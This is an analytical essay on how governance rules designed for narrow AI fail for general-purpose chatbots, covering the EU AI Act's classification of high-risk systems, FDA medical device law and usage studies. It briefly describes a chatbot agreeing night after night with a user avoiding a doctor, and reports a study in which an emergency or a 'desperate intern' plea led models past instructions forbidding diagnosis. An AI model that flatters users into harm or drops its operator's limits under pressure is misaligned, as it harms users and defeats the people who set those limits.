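# Governance assumptions from narrow AI that fail for general-purpose chatbots

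## What rules for narrow AI took for granted

Narrow AI is software that developers build and test for one defined task, such as scoring loan applications or matching faces. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product that a company offers for any task a user can describe. Governments, standards bodies and companies developed many of their procedures for governing AI when most of it was narrow, and they borrowed heavily from older rules for machines, medical devices and databases. Those procedures rely on inherited assumptions that were true of narrow AI or of ordinary software and that nobody then had much reason to question.

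### One loan, two systems

Suppose a bank wants software to help it decide who gets a loan. It trains a model on past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, to estimate the probability of default from an applicant's income, debts and payment history. The output is one number. The bank sets a cut-off, and a loan officer reviews the cases near it. Anyone checking the system knows to measure how often the estimate was wrong, in which direction, and whether it was wrong more often for some groups than for others. This check has a well-known gap, since nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Each refusal is dated and on file, and US lending law entitles the aggrieved applicant to the main reasons for it.

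Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether the rate on a loan offer is fair. She then uploads a photograph of a rash on her arm, and later asks who keeps the house in a divorce, explaining that the loan is to pay her lawyer. One product responds to all three requests, and what she typed about the loan may shape its answer about the house. No banker, doctor or lawyer takes part. To measure the system's error rate, someone would first have to define an error, and the question about the house may have several defensible answers. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, that developers of narrow systems settle this early because they have to define a correct output before they can train towards it.

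A chatbot is a product built on a trained general-purpose model. The product also includes the company's written instructions to the model, filters, stored notes about the user and connections to other software. Rules can apply to either the model or the product, and the choice matters. A model's tendency to invent facts will also appear in a tool that a bank has built on it and packaged to look narrow. Whether the chatbot retains last week's conversation depends on the product.

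Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, much of AI reached people through specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) describe the turn to chatbots since then as one of the sharpest shifts towards a single way of using computers in recent history. They blame companies' choices for the shift and want more task-specific tools again. One effect of the shift is capability convergence, in which one product combines functions that people once got from separate products and professions, each under its own rules.

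### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced that milestone in August, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported two months later on how fast the app had grown. The two companies' figures show the order of magnitude but cannot be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people must use both products. A flaw in either product can reach a substantial part of humanity within days, whereas a flaw in a bank's scoring model reaches that bank's applicants.

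The uses are correspondingly mixed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people use accounts they manage themselves mainly for practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. Making and analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages and was growing fastest. Survey answers give a better idea of the stakes. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 42% said they use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4%, equivalent to roughly ten million people, for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% said they use them for tasks at work. People may well under-report the more embarrassing uses.

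Estimates of health's share of ChatGPT traffic vary with what one counts. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports an OpenAI estimate that health care accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their complete ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them, which yielded about 825,000 exchanges. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, followed by finance at 9.4%. So the example of an evening that runs from a loan to a rash is realistic, at least for committed users.

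To take part, these users needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and on average they had been active for 714 days. Their conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average, presumably because people return to old threads. This sample shows what long use looks like but is little help in judging how common it is. For that, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is more useful, though it covers only adults and leaves out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days. Six months after signing up, the users in its sample sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

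The choice of data can hide all this. Researchers often use WildChat, a large public collection of conversations from a third-party site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of its users appear in only one conversation. An evaluator who drew test cases from WildChat would conclude that people use a chatbot once and don't return.

### Where the procedures come from

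Product safety law is the oldest of the sources. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must consider the hazards of its normal use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which are few for a product like a toaster. Medical device law relies more on the maker's own statements. In the United States, a product's "intended use" determines whether it counts as a device and how much evidence the maker must supply. Regulators infer that use largely from what the maker claims for the product. The same software can be a regulated device if its maker sells it for diagnosing skin disease, but not if the maker sells it for organising photographs.

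Data protection law contributed the principle of purpose limitation. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must name a specific purpose when it collects personal data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. Machine-learning researchers proposed the model card in 2019. It is a short standard document in which developers list a model's intended uses, known limits and test results for different groups of people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. An organisation that follows it first maps the context in which it will use a system, then measures and manages the risks in that context. The EU AI Act, which sorts many systems into risk levels by their purpose, drew on these ideas and above all on product safety.

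These sources differ considerably in legal force, and NIST's framework has none, but they all start from a written statement of the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies for it. Everything else follows from that statement. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work, as the bank does. The intended purpose is easy to write for the bank's system, but the chatbot company can accurately write "a helpful assistant for any task", which gives a tester no basis for designing tests.

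### The assumptions

Rules for narrow AI rest mainly on four assumptions. One is that use is episodic, meaning that people use the system in separate sessions and a reviewer can judge each session without knowing about the others. Loan scoring fits this assumption well because the model computes each score once and keeps nothing from the previous applicant. But chatbots allow sustained use, in which people talk with the system repeatedly over weeks or months and earlier conversations shape later ones.

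Another assumption is separability, the idea that one can split up a system's functions and give each its own rules and regulator. Chatbots have many functions, and a single question can involve more than one. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that nearly 2 million ChatGPT messages a week concern health insurance, including how to compare plans and handle claims. A question about whether a plan will cover an operation is partly medical and partly financial, and an answer that addressed only one part would be poor.

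Procedures also assume that the context of use is known in advance, so that a tester can reproduce it. The bank knows who its applicants are and what its staff will do with the score, but Google doesn't learn what a Gemini user wants until the user starts a conversation. By Google's figures, 63% of users speak to the app, and one in five sessions of its live voice mode also involves a camera feed or a shared screen. On Android phones, the app can act in more than 40 other apps. Each of these features widens the range of situations that a test before release would have to cover.

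The fourth assumption is that harm falls on identifiable individuals, who can complain, sue or at least appear in a report. Many harms from chatbots fit that description, but others are population-scale effects, which are visible only across many users. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models of different sizes from several companies were asked for a metaphor for time, and all gave one of the same two. A stale metaphor leaves no individual user worse off, so no one has a reason to complain, but the culture may change if a billion people get the same two.

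Two further assumptions support these. Procedures for narrow AI tend to suppose that a professional stands between the system and the person it affects, and that this professional makes up for much of what the system lacks. A loan officer, for example, knows about the local factory closure and remembers the applicant from last year. Much chatbot use involves no such professional. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and work and coursework made up the rest.

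The last assumption is that the product doesn't change after it is tested, so last year's result is still evidence today. The study by Karnam and colleagues hints at how much a chatbot can change while keeping the same name, in this case ChatGPT. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the study period, most noticeably after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Users had also grown used to the product, so the new model may not account for the whole rise.

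| Assumption | Procedure that rests on it | Property of chatbots that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Use is episodic | Grading a sample of outputs one at a time | Earlier conversations shape later answers |
| Functions are separable | Giving each function to the regulator for its sector | One answer can mix medical, financial and legal advice |
| The context of use is known in advance | Classifying and testing a system by its intended purpose | Users choose the task after release |
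| Harm falls on identifiable individuals | Complaints, incident reports and lawsuits | Small effects spread over very many users |
| A professional stands between system and person | Duties on deployers to have a human check outputs | People consult the product directly, often at home |
| The product stays as tested | Approval or assessment before release | The provider changes models and features under one name |

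### When an assumption has failed

A strained assumption may still hold well enough to be useful. It has failed when the procedure resting on it breaks down in one of three ways:

- **Nobody can carry the procedure out.** A tester must report an error rate for every intended use, and the intended use is "anything".
- **The procedure gives a wrong answer.** An official files a chatbot under low-risk writing aids because its provider describes it as one, while a large share of its users ask it for medical advice.
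- **Someone carries the procedure out correctly and it still misses the harm.** A reviewer reads a month of one user's conversations message by message, finds each reply acceptable, and has no way to register that the user has stopped seeing her friends.

When nobody can carry out a procedure, the failure is visible because a form stays blank or a deadline passes. The other two failures are more dangerous because the paperwork is complete, so people need evidence from outside the procedure to notice that anything is wrong.

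Narrow AI was often governed badly, even though the procedures for checking it could work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The same year Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending, did no better than people with little or no training in criminal justice. Both products were already in use, and the researchers exposed their faults with the kind of check that the procedures call for. They took a fixed task, looked up the right answers and counted errors by group. The companies and public bodies responsible had either not run such checks or not acted on the results.

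That suggests telling the two apart by asking whether a regulator with ample money, expert staff and full cooperation from the company would get the right result by following the existing procedure. If so, the problem is difficulty, and the remedy is resources or enforcement. If the regulator would still get a blank form or a false assurance, the assumption has failed. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Narrow systems were slow and expensive to build, which, as Relins and Birks note, kept them few enough for scrutiny to keep up, whereas a user can put a chatbot to a new use by typing one sentence. A large enough regulator could in principle examine every use, but no government will pay for one.

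One can also reasonably argue that little of this is new. Spreadsheets, telephones and search engines have no single purpose either, and the law regulates what people do with them. A bank that scores applicants by pasting their files into a chatbot is still a lender, and the applicants it rejects are still entitled to reasons. The deployer chooses the purpose that the provider left open, which provides a context to test in and someone to hold responsible. This argument seems right for much use at work. It is weaker for use at home, where the woman with the loan, the rash and the divorce chooses the purpose and bears the risk herself. She has no deployer, so the law that still protects her, chiefly consumer protection and product liability, has to apply to the provider.

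## Stating a purpose and assigning a risk level

Most frameworks start by having the provider state what its product is for, as with intended use in US device law. Under the EU AI Act, that statement can place a system in a legal category that carries many duties. EU officials have also tried hardest to fit chatbots into this procedure.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Providers of limited-risk systems mainly have to disclose the use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a machine. Providers of the remaining systems have no specific duties.

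Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the provider of a high-risk system must run risk-management and quality-management systems, control the quality of its training data, keep detailed technical documentation, write instructions for deployers, register the system in a public EU database and monitor it after sale.

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the intended setting and circumstances of use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official account of how to apply that definition. The evidence for a system's purpose is the provider's instructions, advertising, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation.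 The provider classifies its own system, and public authorities check the result. The Act treats "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, as use outside the intended purpose.

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. Software that only assists users or makes a service more convenient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A chatbot that helps a lift's owner read the manual would therefore not count as a safety component, unlike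 software that stops the lift when a cable slips.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. The entries are fairly specific. Employment includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and essential services includes credit scoring. The bank in the earlier example would find its system on the list in a few minutes.

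Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence the decision and does any one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment that a person then makes. WSGR Data Advisor gives the example of software that organises CVs so that recruiters can search them. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

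### A purpose of "anything"

On a narrow reading, a stated purpose of "any task" names no particular use and so matches nothing in Annex III. The chatbot is then wrongly assigned one of the lower risk levels, even though recruiters, teachers and benefits officers use it for work that Annex III lists. On a broad reading, "any task" includes ranking applicants, marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims, so the chatbot matches every entry and its provider must comply for all of them, which may be impossible.

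The exceptions in Article 6(3) don't solve this problem, because each describes what a system does, and a chatbot's task changes whenever the user types something new. A chatbot can put CVs into a common format, which is procedural, and then rank them in reply to the next message. The setting matters as much as the task. According to WSGR Data Advisor, grading software is high-risk at a university but not in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification. A chatbot company may receive the same essay and the same request for a mark from a lecturer and from someone learning French for fun.

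The Commission addressed the problem in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the provider's materials.

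DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm also describes a rival view, that the user of a general-purpose tool defines its purpose and may take on the provider's duties. That view fits how people use chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use the *provider* intends.

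The Commission's reading also poses a problem, because foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 counts the foreseeability of a use as a reason for placing it inside. One can reconcile the two by treating misuse as what the provider has ruled out and foreseeable use as what it has left open. That seems the most natural interpretation, since a company that promises help with anything has stated a purpose, though a very broad one. The scope of that purpose then depends heavily on how well the company has drafted its exclusions.

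The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026. In September, the Commission's service desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described the text as a draft awaiting formal adoption, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

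### One chatbot and 400 job applications

Suppose a wholesaler receives 400 applications for a dozen warehouse jobs, and a recruiter wants a chatbot to read the CVs and rank the best thirty. Annex III covers this use. According to DLA Piper's account of the draft, tools that score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, even if the recruiter makes the final decision. The exceptions are unlikely to apply, because ranking people on their work histories looks a lot like profiling. Splitting the job between several tools wouldn't avoid the high-risk classification either, since the Commission would consider whether the tools together shape the outcome.

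If the chatbot company advertises an assistant for every task and rules out no uses, its chatbot is high-risk under paragraph 12. The company then has all of a provider's duties, including a pre-market assessment that the chatbot meets the Act's requirements. The wholesaler, as a deployer, must follow the company's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the rankings, keep the logs under its control and tell applicants that it is using AI. If one company built both the chatbot and the underlying model, the omnibus law puts that company under the Commission's AI Office, while the wholesaler still answers to a national authority.

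Suppose the terms of service forbid using the chatbot to select staff, but the company's website features a customer that used it to halve its hiring time. The Commission would disregard the prohibition. The duties would be divided as before, although the wholesaler would also be in breach of contract. The case is harder if the terms forbid the use and the advertising promises help "with all your work" without mentioning recruitment. Authorities could reasonably disagree about whether the company has limited the purpose consistently. If they accept the exclusion, the wholesaler has been using the chatbot outside its intended purpose, which changes the wholesaler's legal role. An employer in this position can't be sure which duties it has without studying the chatbot company's marketing.

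A more careful company would exclude staff selection everywhere, from the usage policy to the sales brochure. Its chatbot would then not be high-risk on this ground, and the company would owe no high-risk duties for recruitment. A wholesaler that respected the exclusion and ranked its applicants some other way would owe none either. Paragraph 12 concerns what the company writes and does not require the chatbot to refuse to assess CVs, though a refusal would presumably help to show that the company is serious about the exclusion. The exclusion has a commercial cost. Many providers promote their products for human resources, legal research and public-sector decisions, as DLA Piper notes, and a company that wanted to avoid the high-risk category altogether would have to exclude every use in Annex III.

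The last variant has the same exclusion, but the recruiter uploads the CVs anyway. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The wholesaler may therefore have to produce technical documentation for a model it has never examined, show that the training data was suitable and certify the system.

The omnibus law rewrote Article 25(2) to help new providers of this kind. The original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, or face fines. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". An exclusion careful enough to keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category will probably also free the company from having to help. The wholesaler may still be able to get help under Article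 25(4), which calls for a written agreement on information and access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a company that had forbidden the use seems to have little reason to sign one.

In this variant, the duties fall on the party least able to perform them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may soften this result. They could explain whether a recruiter can change a system's purpose with an afternoon's work. If that counts as a change of purpose, many small employers could become providers of AI systems without realising it.

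The example is hypothetical for now because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The omnibus law postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until the high-risk rules apply, applicants have to rely on equality and data protection law.

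### The separate track for models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one during negotiations. That chapter regulates models by their capabilities, so a company can't avoid it by carefully wording a model's stated purpose.

The track has two tiers. The lower one covers any model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if it generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission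 can designate other models too. Providers of upper-tier models must also evaluate them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission presents the code as comparable to an official standard, but following it does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

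The code's safety chapter names four risks that every provider in the upper tier must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Much of the rest concerns how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment that requires a provider to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work.

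Harmful manipulation is the item closest to everyday conversation. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This description suits a propaganda campaign, but it fits poorly when a chatbot agrees, night after night, with a user who is talking himself out of seeing a doctor, because there may be no strategy and he is the only target. Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions public mental health as an example, so a conscientious company has a reason to include such conversations in its assessment.

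The Act's definition of systemic risk makes it harder for a regulator to insist that excessive agreement with users counts as one, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and excessive agreement occurs in much weaker ones. A companion app built on a small, cheap model could do considerable damage without reaching the upper tier. The systemic-risk track also governs models, whereas stored memories, a chosen personality and reminders to come back are features of a product. The track covers dangers that no statement of purpose would have revealed, but it mostly does little about ordinary conversational harm.

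The omnibus law points to a third possibility for chatbots that are, or are part of, a platform or search engine the EU has designated as "very large". Regulators are to start from the yearly risk assessment that the Digital Services Act already requires for these services. That assessment covers the service as people use it, including its design and its effects on users' wellbeing, so it comes closer to addressing everyday harm than either track of the AI Act. It is required only for designated services, and designation depends on the number of users in the EU.

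### How far the concept stretches

Paragraph 12 gives some support to the view that existing law can cope. The definition of intended purpose dates from before ChatGPT, and the Commission has applied it to chatbots without changing its wording. This shows that the classification can extend to chatbots. It is harder to say whether a provider whose chatbot has become high-risk for every listed use could then do what the Act requires.

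A chatbot provider could meet some of the duties. Quality management, record-keeping, registration and incident handling concern how a company runs itself, and one set of arrangements can serve many uses. Other duties depend on the use. The provider has to test against measures suited to the intended purpose, with data that reflects the people and setting concerned, and tell deployers how accurate the system is and how to oversee it. For applicant ranking, it could collect past applications, ask experienced recruiters to judge them and check whether the chatbot marks down women or older people. But a test on applications for warehouse jobs in Lyon is weak evidence of how the chatbot would rank nurses in Warsaw. The provider would also have to repeat the exercise for exam marking, credit scoring, benefits claims and all the other uses, in the EU's 24 official languages, for institutions whose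 procedures it doesn't know.

The largest providers could afford serious tests of a chatbot for recruitment in a dozen occupations. Testing on that scale is difficult but possible, so to that extent providers can still be assumed to test for a system's uses before sale. The assumption fails for the full list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, because a test has to reproduce the context of use, and deployers supply that context only after the chatbot is on sale.

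A defender of the draft can answer that nobody expects a provider to comply for every use, and that paragraph 12 is meant to make companies choose which uses to support. A company can exclude staff selection from its general chatbot and sell a separate recruitment product, built on the same model, with its own instructions and test results. That product has a known task and a known kind of customer, so the procedures designed for narrow AI work again. This is a good answer for professional markets, and separate products are probably the best outcome the draft could bring about. But it depends on employers buying the recruitment product when they already have a general chatbot that will do the job.

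It does little for people at home, because Annex III mostly lists uses by institutions that make decisions about people. The woman who asked about her loan, her rash and her divorce was not using the chatbot in any of the listed ways. She was judging a lender's offer, but the credit entry covers lenders judging borrowers, and the legal research entry covers courts and similar bodies. Her photograph of the rash would matter only if the chatbot counted as a medical device. If Europeans turn to chatbots for medical advice and emotional support, as some Americans in the Pew survey did, a provider could fully comply with paragraph 12 and owe them nothing extra for those uses. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, none of which covers companionship.

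For one kind of harm, the Parliament and Council have already stopped relying on purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned the sale of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. A provider can't avoid this second test by describing its product as a general image tool, because an investigator can try to obtain the material and see whether the safeguards hold. The method suits a harm that is complete in a single image and that officials can recognise on sight. Applying it to bad advice, or to a dependence that grows over months, would first require describing the outcome precisely enough for an investigator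 to reproduce it.

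## Assigning one system to a sector and a regulator

A provider's stated purpose for its product also strongly influences which regulator is responsible for it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software for diagnosing disease, state authorities license doctors, lawyers and schoolteachers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises larger investment advisers. In the European Union, the European Commission supervises the largest search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Each field has its own rules because separate products and professions once supplied these services. The division has advantages because recognizing a dangerous dose takes different expertise from recognizing a bad investment.

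This arrangement requires each regulator to have a function that it can examine on its own. A smartphone mostly meets that condition. It may carry a banking app and an app that checks heart rhythm, but each has its own code and usually its own maker, so an official can examine one and ignore the other. A chatbot's capabilities are harder to separate, because one model produces all the answers and the content of one answer shapes the next.

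### One conversation about insulin

Suppose a man in Ohio with type 2 diabetes has woken several nights in a row shaking and sweating, and asks a chatbot what is wrong. It replies that his blood sugar may be falling too low overnight. He asks whether he should take less insulin in the evening. Then he asks for a letter appealing his insurer's refusal to pay for a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the skin that can sound an alarm when blood sugar drops.

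| Request | Who would once have answered | Rules they work under |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the night sweats? | A doctor, or symptom-checking software | State medical licensing; federal device law if the software offers a diagnosis |
| Should I take less insulin? | A doctor or pharmacist, or dosing software | State medical and pharmacy licensing; federal device law |
| Write an appeal to my insurer | A lawyer or a patient advocate | State limits on who may practise law |

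The insurer has its own regulators, usually the state insurance department or, for many employers' plans, the US Department of Labor. If the man lived in the EU and the chatbot looked up the insurer's policy on the web, the rules for search engines could apply too.

The appeal must argue that the monitor is medically necessary, and the best evidence for that is the low blood sugar at night. The chatbot's guess about the night sweats therefore becomes the main argument of a quasi-legal document. If the guess is wrong and an infection is causing the sweats, the letter is wrong too. A lawyer checking the letter would probably find it well drafted, and a doctor checking the insulin advice would never see the letter. People have always carried information from their doctor to their lawyer, but each professional was responsible for one step and could question what the client brought.

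### When US law treats software as a medical device

The FDA has authority over a chatbot if its intended use includes diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. Under the rule on intended use, officials infer "objective intent" from evidence and need not take the company's word for it. The evidence can include advertising, other statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The FDA added design to the wording in 2021 but described this as longstanding policy in its official explanation, which Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes.

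A company's knowledge of how people use its product can also count as evidence of its intended use, even if the company never advertised that use. But according to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely because a company knows that health care providers are using an authorised or exempt device in that way. This limit protects manufacturers when doctors depart from the label, but as worded it does not cover a company whose product is neither authorised nor exempt and whose users are patients.

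Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also lists some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, which is excluded only if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations. None of these exclusions obviously covers a chatbot that tells a patient how much insulin to take.

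The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the agency's advisers, sorts products into three groups: products that are not devices, devices the FDA leaves alone because they pose so little risk, and devices it actively oversees. Software that analyses a particular patient's case and recommends treatment to that patient falls in the third group. The paper adds that developers of general-purpose models usually do not intend them as devices, although a company may build a device on top of one. This doesn't settle the status of ChatGPT, which is itself a product.

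### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Users in the United States can connect their medical records to it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the service can explain test results, help users prepare for appointments and compare insurance options based on their past use of health care. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also stated that the service "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

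*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a May 2026 article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that this disclaimer fails. Under the FDA's rule, a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about intent. OpenAI knows that people will ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying mark on the skin, and it could have built the product to refuse. Martin and Peile treat the lack of such a barrier as a design feature, and therefore as evidence of OpenAI's intent. They argue that one diagnostic function would be enough to bring the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

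Much of this fits the wording of the rule. OpenAI's announcement adds some evidence, since it says doctors helped shape how urgently the product encourages users to see a clinician, which is close to triage. The argument from missing barriers is too broad on its own, because a search engine doesn't stop people from diagnosing themselves either. Martin and Peile answer that older medical websites give every reader the same page, whereas ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's own records. That distinction is a good one and matches the FDA's concern with advice about a particular patient, but it would also apply to ordinary ChatGPT as soon as a user pasted in blood test results.

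The opposing view is that a general tool only supplies information, as a library does. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, defended this view in January 2026, when the agency relaxed its guidance on decision support and wellness products. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quotes him on products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google": "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither guidance document mentions AI specifically, although Makary presented both as promoting AI innovation.

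Makary's remark is mainly about what the FDA can realistically police. As a legal argument, the comparison with a library suits ordinary ChatGPT better than it suits a product with "Health" in its name that reads the user's medical records. In practice, the FDA still doesn't regulate commercial chatbots, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. If Martin and Peile are right about the rule, the agency could start regulating them without new legislation.

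### General models that give device-like advice

A general model can act outside the purpose its maker states for it. The FDA's 2024 paper illustrates this with an app that tells users whether published studies report an interaction between a herb and a drug. The agency generally leaves such apps alone because they pose little risk. If the maker rebuilt the app with a generative model, the app might also recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice the maker never meant to offer.

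Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), tested how well instructions prevent this. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 that they were support tools in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation. The instructions said the models must not replace a professional's judgement and would break the rules by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. They then asked each model for advice on preventive care and on an emergency: a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. After that, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, giving 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They also repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the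 instructions.

| Request | Model | Device-like responses, instructions only | Device-like responses, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Emergency | Llama-3 | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | GPT-4 | 80% | 68% |
| Intern's plea | Llama-3 | 36% | 76% |

The preventive care figures describe final answers, but Llama-3 sometimes began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies, and Llama-3's rate after the intern's plea more than doubled. Some recommendations, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug through a vein, were suitable only for a trained clinician.

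Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their list of Llama-3's recommendations. The list includes aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. It would also be strange to count refusing to help in an emergency as safe, and the researchers acknowledge that bystanders are supposed to give adrenaline or the overdose drug naloxone.

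Both models are long out of date, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The FDA has also revised the guidance since then. More fundamentally, device law depends on the maker's intent, so device-like output does not by itself make a chatbot a device. Still, the experiment shows why a company can't rely on a paragraph of instructions to keep a general model outside device regulation. Weissman and colleagues suggest that such models may need a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support that isn't tied to a particular disease, but they say nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety of something so broad.

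### UpDoc, a conversation around a calculator

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025. The database lists the app under "Calculator, Drug Dose". The 510(k) route is open to moderate-risk devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For UpDoc, that device was an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav.

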